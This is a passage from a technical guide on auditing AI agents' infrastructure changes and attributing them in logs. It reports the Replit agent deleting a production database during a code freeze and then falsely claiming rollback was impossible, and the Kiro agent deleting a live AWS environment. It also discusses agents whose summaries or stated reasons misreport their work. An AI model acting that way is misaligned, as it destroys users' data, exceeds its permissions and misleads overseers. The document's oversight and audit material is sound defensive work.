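| Restart complete | The program is running | It may be unable to reach its database |
| Health check passed | The program answers a test request | Real payments may still fail |
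| Payments back to normal | Customers can pay again | The original fault may return |

An agent's closing summary is even less direct evidence of the service's state. The model writes it from the text in its context, including its plans, earlier conclusions and tool responses. If a tool reported a successful restart, the summary will probably describe a successful repair, and if the agent misread a log, the summary will probably repeat the mistake. An audit log entry, by contrast, is written by the system that carried out the operation, whether or not the agent understood what it did. An engineer therefore needs other evidence to check the summary's claims.

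Research benchmarks have the same weakness. According to C and Yashwanth's *Executable Ground Truth*, most benchmarks for agents score the agent's description of its work rather than the work's effect. In their benchmark, TraceRoot, an agent has to edit the faulty source file, and a test then runs the system end to end. Three models with reasoning enabled repaired all five incidents. Three without it repaired one each, mostly because they never finished, and a benchmark based on written reports would miss that failure. Five incidents are too few to rank the models.

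### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose users create software by describing what they want. The agent's job was to write code rather than repair infrastructure, but the incident is relevant because the agent's statements about the damage and about recovery were unreliable.

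By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the production database after nine days of work. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order in eleven all-caps warnings. The agent could still change live data because development and production used the same database, which SaaStr had not realised. It ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned no results.

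Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," although the project was only nine days old by SaaStr's account. When Lemkin asked it to score the damage, it gave itself 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware, and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". The model produced this explanation afterwards, in reply to questions, so it is not evidence of what caused the deletion.

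The agent also told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that describes a rollback as covering database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still restore.

SaaStr calls this deception and writes that the agent tried to conceal what it had done. It also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, which is enough to explain the false statement about recovery without any intent to deceive. SaaStr's article includes no log of the agent's commands, so readers cannot check the claim of concealment.

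Accounts of the deletion itself conflict. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent's claim to have deleted the database was wrong and that he should have challenged it. Yet Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. Lemkin probably meant that the data was not permanently lost, but the published accounts do not make this clear.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases and improve its rollback system. Replit also gave the agent access to the internal documentation and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent but prevents it from changing anything. SaaStr considered the separation of databases the most important change, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's documentation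 now shows a rollback screen that lists what a rollback will affect and includes a checkbox for the database.

### Correct answers with wrong explanations

A diagnosis can name the right service and still be wrong about what happened there. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that many evaluations compare the wording of an agent's diagnosis with a reference answer, which can hide errors in part of the diagnosis.

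*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could trace how a fault led to a symptom, as well as name the faulty service. The researchers knew where each fault began, so they could follow its effects forward to the symptom and label every step. The scores given earlier (76.0% for naming at least one correct service, 61.5% for doing so with a verified path, and 20.7% for naming the complete set of causes) are averages across 11 leading models. About one in five of the correct names therefore came without a verified path. The low score for the complete set matters even more for silent failures, because if a failure has two causes and the agent repairs only one, the symptoms may fade enough for the alarm to stop while the other cause remains.

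A better model doesn't necessarily give a better explanation. Lu and colleagues scored how well agents reconstructed the links through which a fault had spread from one service to another. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct links}}{\text{links claimed} + \text{true links}}$$

If there are three true links and an agent claims three but gets only two right, it scores 0.67. In ThinkDepth.ai, replacing Qwen3.5-plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of correctly identified services from 79.2% to 90.0%. Among the correct answers, the link score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

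Sonnet misidentified which side of a call was at fault in 86.0% of its failed investigations, and Qwen did so in 61.5% of its own. In the payment example, an agent making this mistake would blame the checkout service because its calls to the payment service are failing. It might then restart a healthy checkout service without fixing the fault. In more than half of the failures with either model, the agent had also never tested the link it claimed between two services. Failed investigations usually took more steps than successful ones.

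The OpenRCA 2.0 results date from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and there appear to be no published scores for newer models. The closest substitutes are two benchmarks from Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software. On *RCA Bench*, which tests whether a model can find the root cause, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both score a perfect 1.000. On *Blast Radius Bench* (2026), where a model has to reconstruct the chain of failures, they lead with 0.726 and 0.688. The size of the gap means little because the two benchmarks use different tasks and the second has only 17 scenarios, but its direction matches the larger studies.

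Scores are also lower when a benchmark penalises extra causes. Hugging Face explains that on ITBench-AA, a model loses points if it names the true root cause but also lists components that were only affected by it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published results in May. An extra cause is a minor flaw in a written report, but an agent with permission to make changes may act on it and "repair" a component that was working.

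Invented causes carry the same risk. If an agent acts on one, it can introduce a second fault while the first continues. It may then write a convincing summary of the fault and the repair.

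## What a traceable record of a change contains

A change record is the full account of one change, from its actor and trigger to its verified outcome. Software has to write most of it during the change, because engineers cannot reconstruct some fields later. When a repair does harm without setting off an alarm, they may start investigating weeks later, with only the records that software kept at the time.

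### One change, field by field

Suppose a shop's search service runs as four copies on Kubernetes, and each copy loads the whole product catalogue into memory when it starts. On Tuesday the catalogue nearly doubles in size. The copies exceed their 1 GB memory limit, so Kubernetes kills them. An agent raises the limit to 2 GB after an engineer approves the change. The record might look like this, with invented names and numbers.

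| Field | Entry | Question it answers after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Change `chg-0417`, investigation `inc-2291` | Which other records belong to this change? |
| Actor | Repair agent, using the account `search-repair` | What made the change? |
| Delegator | Search team's policy 12, which its lead signed on 3 September | Who allowed the agent to make changes like this? |
| Trigger | Alert `alert-7731` at 14:02:10, "search copy killed for exceeding memory" | Why did the agent act at that moment? |
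| Evidence consulted | Memory readings for all four copies, 13:30 to 14:03; the platform's kill messages; catalogue size of 610 MB on Monday and 1,080 MB on Tuesday | What information did the agent have? |
| Alternatives rejected | Restart: copies fill up again within a minute. Roll back the release: no release for nine days | Did the agent consider the right repair? |
| Exact call | Patch the Deployment `search`, set the memory limit to 2 GB, only if its version is still 58211 | What did the agent ask for, precisely? |
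| State before | Limit 1 GB, version 58211, two of four copies running | What did the change replace? |
| State after | Limit 2 GB, version 58240, read back from the platform | Did the setting take effect? |
| Approval | Dana Ruiz approved this exact call at 14:05:40 | Did a person see the change, and in what form? |
| Postcondition | Four copies running by 14:15; then no memory kills and under 0.1% failed searches for 30 minutes | What would have counted as success? |
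| Measured outcome | No kills, 0.02% failed searches, memory steady at 1.3 GB | Did the repair work? |
| Rollback handle | Revision 31 of the Deployment, which restores the 1 GB limit | How can someone undo it? |
| Versions | Exact model name, hash of the prompt, releases of the tools and the harness | Which other changes might share the same defect? |

An on-call engineer who suspects that a change caused an outage needs the exact call, the prior state and the rollback handle within minutes. The trigger, evidence and alternatives matter more in the review a few days later. The versions can matter months later. If one model version turns out to misread memory graphs, engineers can find and check every change it made.

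The record has separate fields for the actor, the delegator and the approver because each is responsible for something different. The agent made the call, the team's lead allowed it to handle such cases, and Ruiz approved this one. A log with a single "user" field omits at least two of them, and if other programs share the agent's account, even the actor is uncertain.

The approval has to refer to the exact call. If Ruiz approves "increase search memory" and the agent then sets 20 GB, the record will contain a genuine approval and a change she never saw. To prevent this, the harness can store a hash of the approved call with the approval. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The harness can then hash the call the agent tries to make and refuse it if the hash differs from the stored one.

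### Evidence and reasons

The record needs to include the monitoring query, its time range and a copy of the result, because a link to a dashboard may later show less detail. Many monitoring systems delete detailed readings after a few weeks and keep only averages. An hourly average would not show that each copy of the search service filled its memory within a minute of starting.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the record of an investigation should separate observed facts, each tied to a source and a time interval, from inferences, each with its uncertainty stated. It should also identify the tests meant to distinguish competing explanations. In the search example, the kill messages are observations, "the larger catalogue caused the kills" is an inference, and comparing Monday's catalogue with Tuesday's was the test. If the agent mixes these into one paragraph, a reviewer has to work out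 which sentences she can check.

The agent's stated reasoning may also not reflect what drove its action. For example, its prompt might include a runbook line that recommends raising the limit after memory kills. The agent could follow that line but then write a sound explanation based on the catalogue, in much the same words it would have used if the catalogue had been the reason. One way to check is to rerun the agent several times with the catalogue sizes removed from its evidence. If it still raises the limit in nearly every run, the catalogue probably wasn't the reason. This test only works if the harness saved the inputs and the provider still offers the same model.

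Recorded reasons are still worth keeping because many contain checkable claims. For example, an engineer can check "no release for nine days" against the deployment history, whether or not it influenced the decision.

The harness should also write the record in two parts, recording the intended call before sending it and the result afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, the record will have a call but no result, and engineers will know to check whether the change happened. If it waited until the end to write the record, a crash after sending the call would leave the platform with a new memory limit and no record of the change.

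### What standard logs keep by default

Parts of such a record already exist in agent telemetry and audit logs, so few organisations will build one from nothing. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, has conventions that fix field names so that different tools can read the same data. It divides a request trace into spans, each describing one timed operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agent runs, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the agent's model and tool calls. Kubernetes' *Auditing* and AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describe the control-plane audit logs.

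| | OpenTelemetry agent spans | Kubernetes audit log | AWS CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| When recording starts | When developers add it to the harness | When an administrator supplies a policy | Automatically, for management events |
| Typical contents | Agent, model, tool name, timing, errors | Caller, time, resource, type of operation | Caller, time, operation, parameters, source address |
| Off until someone enables it | Prompts, messages, tool arguments and results | Request and response bodies | Data events, storage beyond 90 days |
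| Missing from a standard entry | Approval and delegator | Purpose of the change | Purpose of the change, results of read-only calls |

With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the trace of the search repair would show that the agent called a tool named, say, `patch_deployment` at 14:05:52. It would not show the search service or the new limit, because both are arguments of the tool call, and the defaults leave arguments out.

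The defaults protect privacy and save storage. An agent that investigates failed payments may read log lines with customers' names and addresses, and those lines then become part of the next prompt. Prompts also take up a lot of space. Suppose an investigation takes 40 model calls and each adds 2,500 tokens (word fragments) to the conversation. If every span contains the whole conversation so far, the trace stores about 2 million tokens, or roughly 8 MB of text, for a 0.4 MB conversation.

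For production systems with sensitive data or a large volume, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. The team can then give many engineers access to the traces and only a few access to the content. Storing each message once also avoids the repetition. But OpenTelemetry's documentation lists a common format for these references as future work, so one vendor's tool may not be able to follow references written by another's.

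The conventions distinguish the model that the harness requested from the model that answered. The change record should name the model that answered, because a provider can route a general model name to a particular version.

TinyFish, which builds web agents, points out in a commentary that the conventions have no field for whether a policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it. The company thinks they suit developers looking for bugs, but that auditors also need to know who authorised the agent and under what limits. An organisation can add such fields, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

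The standard is also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says the AI conventions have moved to their own repository, so the fields described here come from the version before the move. According to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, the new repository still labels the conventions as in development. A record meant to last for years should therefore state which version it follows.

### Gaps in control-plane logs

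The Kubernetes documentation lists seven questions that the audit log helps answer: what happened, when, who initiated it, on what, where the system observed it, where it came from and where it was going. The list does not include why the change was made, so the harness has to supply the trigger and the evidence.

Kubernetes logs no audit events without a policy file. The policy assigns each request one of four levels: nothing, metadata, metadata with the request body, or metadata with both the request and the response. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* specifies that the first matching rule applies and that a request matching no rule goes unrecorded. If an administrator puts a rule at the top to stop logging an account that makes many requests, the log will also omit every change that account makes, even if a later rule would have recorded it.

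With the example policy in the Kubernetes documentation, the search record would show that `search-repair` patched the Deployment, but not what it changed. A Deployment is the declaration from which Kubernetes creates pods, the units that run containers. The policy logs changes to pods in full, but it doesn't mention `apps`, the resource group that Deployments belong to. They therefore fall under its last rule, which logs only metadata. The new limit would appear in the entries for the new pods, which a controller creates under its own account.

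Even a full request body may lack the old value. The agent's patch could consist of a single instruction:

```
[{"op": "replace",
  "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/resources/limits/memory",
  "value": "2G"}]
```

For a patch, the logged request body contains the patch instructions rather than the complete object. The harness should read and save the old settings just before the call. The version condition in the call confirms that the saved settings are the ones the call replaced.

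KubeDojo's *Module 6.1*, part of a community course, warns that fully logging Secrets, the Kubernetes objects that hold passwords and keys, can copy their contents into the audit store. But metadata alone can miss the part of a request that made a change to access permissions dangerous. The example policy therefore sets the level of detail by resource type, and logs only metadata for Secrets.

AWS CloudTrail is on by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a free record of the past 90 days that nobody can edit. It covers management events, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not data events, which are operations on a resource's contents. The history therefore shows when an agent deletes a storage bucket, but not when it deletes the files inside one. Customers can log data events, but they have to select the resources, and AWS notes that extra charges can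 apply. AWS's *Logging data events* recommends using filters to control the cost, for example by logging only certain operations. For automated repair, deletions and overwrites seem the obvious operations to log.

CloudTrail leaves two further gaps in the evidence field. It leaves the response empty for read-only calls, so it can show that an agent looked up a setting but not the value it got. It also omits request parameters larger than 100 KB unless the customer has configured a store for larger events, so records of the largest changes may be the least detailed.

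### Following one change from alert to control plane

The pieces of the record come from separate systems, and someone has to join them. Matching by time alone is unreliable because CloudTrail records when a request completed according to an AWS machine's clock, while the harness uses its own clock. If two agents change the same service within a second, the timestamps may not be enough to distinguish their changes.

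A correlation identifier is a value that software copies from one step to the next so that an engineer can find all the records of one piece of work. For a change to an AWS resource, the path could look like this:

1. The monitoring system sends the alert with its identifier, `alert-7731`.
2. The harness opens the investigation `inc-2291`, stores the alert's identifier in it, and adds `inc-2291` to every span.
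3. The model requests a tool call, which gets its own identifier, `call_19`.
4. The tool sends the request to AWS. The AWS service that receives it generates a request ID, writes it to CloudTrail, and returns it with the response.
5. The tool saves the request ID next to `call_19`.

An engineer who starts from a suspicious CloudTrail entry can search for its request ID, find `call_19`, and follow `inc-2291` back to the alert. Recording the request ID is easy to forget because the repair works without it. The ID also never reaches the record if the connection breaks after AWS carries out the request but before the response arrives. The engineer then has to search by account, resource and approximate time.

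An agent may put a message on a queue for another program to process later. To preserve the identifier, the sender must copy it into the message and the receiver must read it. If the receiver combines 30 messages into one call, that call can have up to 30 origins, so it needs a list of identifiers.

Suppose an agent cuts how long backups are kept from 30 days to 7, and a nightly batch job then deletes three weeks of backups. The job starts its own trace at 2 AM, with no connection to the agent. Storing the identifier `inc-2291` next to the setting would let the job include that identifier in its log.

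**Shell commands.** A tool that runs shell commands usually produces one span for a whole script, even if the script restarts three processes and deletes a directory. The programs it starts don't receive the identifier unless the harness passes it on, for example in an environment variable, and even then they may not log it. Some commands leave a record at the provider. A sample entry in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes the user's name, the command-line program and the command `cloudtrail.start-logging`, but not the script or the reason for the command. Recording every command line in full would help, but it would also copy any passwords typed there into the log.

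**Web portals.** An agent that clicks through a provider's website may never see the request ID, because the browser handles the response. Its record also contains more steps to sort through. In 2025 tests by Yang and colleagues, an agent using the Azure portal averaged 46 steps on tasks that create virtual machines, while a command-line agent averaged 1.6.

**Controllers.** After the agent patches the Deployment, controllers create the new pods under their own accounts. If the larger pods no longer fit on the existing machines, another controller may rent one, and CloudTrail will record that controller's account instead of the agent's. The harness can reduce this problem by adding `inc-2291` to the Deployment's pod template as an annotation, a free-form note on an object. Kubernetes then copies the annotation to every new pod. On AWS, a resource tag can serve the same purpose, and AWS can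 add tags to CloudTrail entries in specially configured stores. But entries about deleted resources have no resource tags, so this method doesn't work for deletions, which are the hardest changes to reverse.

### Why audit events must not be sampled

A busy service can produce thousands of traces a second, most of them nearly identical. Operators often keep only a random sample, which is enough for estimating rates. If 2% of a million requests fail, a sample of 10,000 will usually estimate the failure rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

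An investigator has a different question. She wants to know who changed the search service on Tuesday, and the other 99 changes that week are no substitute for the missing one. If the system keeps each event independently with probability $p$, the chance of keeping at least one of $n$ actions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Share of events kept | At least one of five actions survives | All five survive |
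|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

If 1% of actions are sampled, an agent that makes five harmful changes leaves no record of any of them about 19 times in 20. Even at a 99% sampling rate, the record is missing at least one of the five about one time in 20.

Many tracing systems keep or drop a whole trace at once, so if all five actions belong to the same trace, the chance of keeping them all is 1%. Some systems instead keep traces that contain errors or took unusually long. That helps with debugging, but it can miss a harmful change that returns a success message within milliseconds.

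Records of changes should go to a separate store that keeps every event, while the service's ordinary traces remain sampled. The volume is usually manageable. If agents make 200 changes a day and each record is 20 KB, a year of records takes up about 1.5 GB.

Audit logs can also lose events without anyone choosing a sampling rate. Kubernetes can send its audit events to an external system, and by default it collects them in a buffer with room for 10,000 and sends them in batches. If events arrive faster than Kubernetes can send them, the buffer fills and the excess is dropped. The default settings allow an average of 10 batches a second of up to 400 events each, or 4,000 events a second. At 6,000 events a second, losses would begin within seconds. Such peaks are most likely during an incident, when controllers replace failed pods and programs retry failed requests.

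Administrators can make Kubernetes wait for the log instead. In the strictest mode, a request fails if the log can't record its arrival. Every change that succeeds then has an entry, but a broken audit store can also block the repair that would fix it. A milder measure is to set an alert on Kubernetes's count of audit events lost to export errors.

CloudTrail entries can arrive late, so an empty search result a few minutes after an incident is weak evidence that nothing happened. AWS adds a note to an entry when a delay, a correction or an outage affected it.

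### Detecting edits to the log

Even a complete log is of little use if the actor under investigation could have changed it. An intruder has a motive to do so, and an agent might do it by accident, for example by deleting old log files to free space on a full disk.

A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$H_i = \text{hash}(H_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

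The symbol $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose a log has five entries and someone deletes the third. A checker calculates $H_1$ and $H_2$ correctly, then calculates the next value from $H_2$ joined to the fourth entry. This value differs from the stored $H_4$, which was calculated from $H_3$, so the checker detects the deletion.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash after the deletion, making the chain consistent again. But its last hash will differ from the original $H_5$, so the system must keep a copy of the latest hash where the log's writer can't alter it, such as in an account belonging to another team. The copy also reveals the removal of entries from the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. If the system exports the hash once an hour, someone can still rewrite entries added since the last export undetected.

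*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect a machine's existing log entries from an intruder who later takes over the machine. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then hashes the key to produce the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at 3 PM finds only the current key and can't calculate the earlier ones, so she can't forge the entries from 2 PM. A trusted machine elsewhere has the first key and can derive all the others to check the log.

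CloudTrail offers a similar chain as an option. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes an hourly digest file that contains the names and hashes of the past hour's log files and the digital signature of the previous digest. To hide an edit to a log file in the customer's storage, an intruder would have to produce a new signed digest, which she can't do without the signing key. The checking tool reads the digests from newest to oldest and, according to AWS, reports the period it can't verify if one is missing, but it can't restore a deleted file. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* suggests requiring a second login factor to delete digest files.

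A simple hash chain is slow to check when an auditor needs only one entry. To prove that an entry belongs to a log with a million entries, the auditor has to recalculate every later hash, about 500,000 on average. A Merkle tree requires far fewer calculations. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains.

In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 is three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3 herself, combines that hash with these three in order, and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million entries is about $2^{20}$, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor also doesn't have to see the other entries, which may concern other customers.

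*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log built on this principle. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed about 3 KB of data to prove that an event was present, while a simple chain might need 800 MB. The design can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's, so an auditor who saved an earlier root can detect later changes to the entries that root covers.

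Tamper evidence conflicts with the deletion of personal data. If an entry contains a customer's address, removing the address breaks the chain just as a malicious edit would. A common solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the log. An administrator can then delete the text without breaking the chain. However, someone could guess a short text, such as a phone number, and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the system should add a random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text.

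None of these schemes can reveal an event that never reached the log. CloudTrail's validation detects changes made to log files after delivery, and a hash chain on a Kubernetes log would still be valid if the buffer had dropped a thousand events. Numbering events at their source exposes some of these losses, because a jump from 5,120 to 5,122 means one event was lost. Numbering cannot reveal an action that never received a number, such as a restart from a shell on a server with no logging. To find that action, an engineer needs a second source that independently recorded its effects.

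## Establishing who or what made a change

When an agent works under an engineer's identity, even a complete and unaltered audit log may not show whether a person or a model chose an action. The control plane checks whose credentials signed a request, but it can't detect who or what decided to send it. The log then records the engineer's identity, which is accurate but may mislead an investigator.

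### How an agent appears as an engineer

On AWS, people and programs usually act through a role, an identity with a set of permissions that they take on for a limited time. When Dana Ruiz, the engineer in the search example, takes on `DeveloperRole`, AWS issues temporary credentials, and her computer signs each request with them. An agent on the same computer can use the same credentials. In its April 2026 guidance on agent access, AWS warns that developers often let agents use the developers' own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role.

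Suppose a request from Ruiz's computer deletes a database table called `search-cache`. Shortened, and with invented names, the CloudTrail entry looks like this:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/DeveloperRole/dana.ruiz",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "DeveloperRole" }
  }
},
"eventName": "DeleteTable"
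```

At least three different events could have produced this entry:

- Ruiz typed the command to delete the table.
- Ruiz told an agent to delete the table, and it did.
- Ruiz told an agent to make search faster, and it decided to delete the table.

If the agent runs AWS's command-line program, the entry shows the same identity in all three cases. Giving the agent its own identity would separate the first case from the other two, but it wouldn't show whether the agent followed an instruction or made its own choice, because the agent sends the same request either way. Determining that requires the prompt and the tool calls, which only the harness can save.

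The shared identity also makes related damage harder to find. If the agent deleted the table because it misread a usage graph, engineers will want to check its other changes. But a search of the log for `DeveloperRole` returns those changes mixed with everything Ruiz did by hand and, if her whole team uses the role, everything her colleagues did.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, led to a public dispute over who or what had caused it. The Financial Times reported on the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make some changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment",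 and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon published a correction that attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, rather than AI. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 Regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

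The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool. In its correction, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December interruption disagree mostly about which cause to blame. By calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, Amazon conceded that they were involved. In its correction, Amazon didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it called the interruption brief without giving a duration.

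### Permission, choice and review

In the Financial Times' account, the interruption had three causes: a role permitted the deletion, Kiro chose it, and no second person reviewed it. Investigators would need different records to verify each cause.

| Cause | Records that would settle it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The role's permissions in mid-December, the history of edits to them, and the audit log entry for the deletion | Amazon's statement that the role was misconfigured |
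| Choice of action | The engineer's instructions, Kiro's tool calls, and its requests for authorisation with the replies | The account of the newspaper's unnamed sources |
| Missing review | The approval rules at the time and the approval record for this change | The sources' account, and Amazon's statement that it later made peer review mandatory |

None of the records in the middle column appears to be public. The Financial Times mentions an internal postmortem, which may well cover all three causes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) sets out both accounts, but it relies on press coverage, a blog post and Amazon's correction, so it adds no first-hand evidence. An automatic classifier also labelled "AI" as the main cause, and anyone who counts AI incidents from the database could mistake that label for a finding.

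Amazon argues that any tool could have done the same, and the role's permissions would have let a person or a script delete the environment too. But an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to. If agents choose drastic repairs more often than people do, the same excess permission is more dangerous when an agent has it.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that claim requires separate counts for agents and people, which is difficult when they share a role. For example, if engineers make 10,000 changes and cause 10 outages, while agents make 1,000 and cause 4, the agents' failure rate is 0.4%, four times the engineers' 0.1%. But if the agents use the engineers' roles, the audit log shows only the combined rate of 14 outages in 11,000 changes, or 0.13%. Amazon may have other records that separate the two groups, but its statements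 include no figures.

Kiro asks for approval by default, so the likely explanations are that an engineer approved the deletion or that someone had configured Kiro to act without asking. If an engineer approved it, she shares responsibility for the decision, and an investigator would want to know how clearly the request described what Kiro was about to delete. If Kiro didn't have to ask, the model made the decision alone, under a setting that a person had chosen. Kiro's own history would show which happened, but the audit log could contain the same deletion either way.

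The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile the new peer review rule with Amazon's claim of simple user error. But peer review is a common protection against human mistakes, so the rule is consistent with both accounts. The rule does suggest that nothing had previously forced a second person to check a change like this one.

### When the agent only gives advice

A similar dispute over Amazon's retail website followed in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal briefing, and only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC also reported that this reference was deleted, according to Fortune (2026).

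Amazon responded with a second correction, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS, and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. However, Roytburg points out that CNBC had obtained a note in which a senior vice president announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

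As with any copilot, a separate identity for the AI tool would not have shown its role in the audit log. The advice would appear only in the tool's own history, or in the change record if the engineer had listed it as evidence. Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI", but engineers would still need a record linking the advice to the change to find other changes that relied on the same wiki page.

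### Naming both the agent and the person

Each agent needs its own role, so a search for the role returns only that agent's changes. AWS recommends that such roles have narrower permissions than the equivalent roles for people. But if the log contains only the agent's role, a reader can no longer tell whom the agent was working for.

AWS can record that person in a field called the source identity. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, this value can't change during a session, and it carries over if the session takes on a further role. Suppose Ruiz's company sets the source identity when she logs in, and her session then takes on the agent's role. The entry for the same deletion becomes:

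```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/SearchRepairAgent/inc-2291",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "SearchRepairAgent" },
    "sourceIdentity": "dana.ruiz"
  }
},
"eventName": "DeleteTable"
```

The role now identifies the agent, the source identity identifies Ruiz, and the session name at the end of the `arn` line identifies the investigation.

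AWS doesn't check whether the source identity is true, so administrators have to control who can set it and to what value, for example by requiring it to match the person's user name. They also have to decide whether Ruiz's own session can take on the agent's role or only the harness can. If her session can, she can also use the role by hand, and the log will show her commands as the agent's. If only the harness can, it has to supply her name, and a bug could make it supply the wrong one.

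A signed token can reduce this problem. The company's login system puts Ruiz's name into the token as the source identity, and the harness presents the token to AWS when it takes on the role. The harness cannot alter the name without invalidating the signature. If the login system issues these tokens only to the harness, Ruiz cannot use them to take on the role by hand.

AWS's central login service, IAM Identity Center, supports another form of delegation. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes sessions in which the agent acts under its role and CloudTrail records the person's user ID with every action. In the sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, this ID is a 36-character code, so an investigator has to look up whose it is. The company therefore needs to keep the list of IDs and names even after people leave.

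According to the same documentation, when an outside company works in a customer's account through AWS's temporary delegation, CloudTrail adds the company's account number to each entry. That number would identify the vendor of a repair agent, but not which of its agents or employees acted.

Short-lived credentials narrow the search for an actor. A dozen scripts may use the same permanent key, and they would all appear in the log under the same identity. AWS's sample code gives an agent credentials that last one hour. If the harness requests new credentials for each investigation, every session belongs to one investigation. An action at 15:20 must come from a session that began at 14:20 or later, and CloudTrail records when each session began. Short-lived credentials don't help if two programs share them during that hour.

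### What a missing label means

Some logs can show that a request came from an agent even when the agent uses an engineer's role. Many agents reach AWS through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. AWS's own MCP server uses the engineer's credentials, but AWS attaches two labels to each request that passes through it. Access rules can test for these labels, and the caller can't forge them because AWS adds them itself. CloudTrail then shows the server's name in the `invokedBy` field.

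Teams that run their own MCP server can attach session tags, such as `AccessType: AI`, when the server assumes a role. The reliability of these tags depends on the server's code. CloudTrail records the tags only in the entry for assuming the role, so an investigator has to match later actions to that entry by session name. The server should therefore give every session a unique name.

The table shows how four ways of deleting the table would appear in the log.

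| How the deletion reached AWS | Role | Source identity | `invokedBy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz types the command | `DeveloperRole` | None | None |
| Agent runs the command with Ruiz's role | `DeveloperRole` | None | None |
| Agent uses AWS's MCP server with Ruiz's role | `DeveloperRole` | None | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` |
| Agent runs the command with its own role | `SearchRepairAgent` | `dana.ruiz` | None |

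The first two rows are identical because an agent that can run shell commands can bypass the MCP server, and its requests then carry no label. A label is therefore good evidence that a request came through the server, but an unlabeled request could have come from either the agent or a person. A separate role for the agent distinguishes its requests from Ruiz's with or without the server, as long as the agent can't also access Ruiz's credentials.

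AWS classifies the calls that its MCP servers make to other services as data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default, so the deletion in the third row could be missing from the log. CloudTrail also omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of certain users, including employees who sign in through their company's login system. AWS's sample entry for a call through its MCP server contains no source identity, so a team that wants both fields would need to test whether they appear together.

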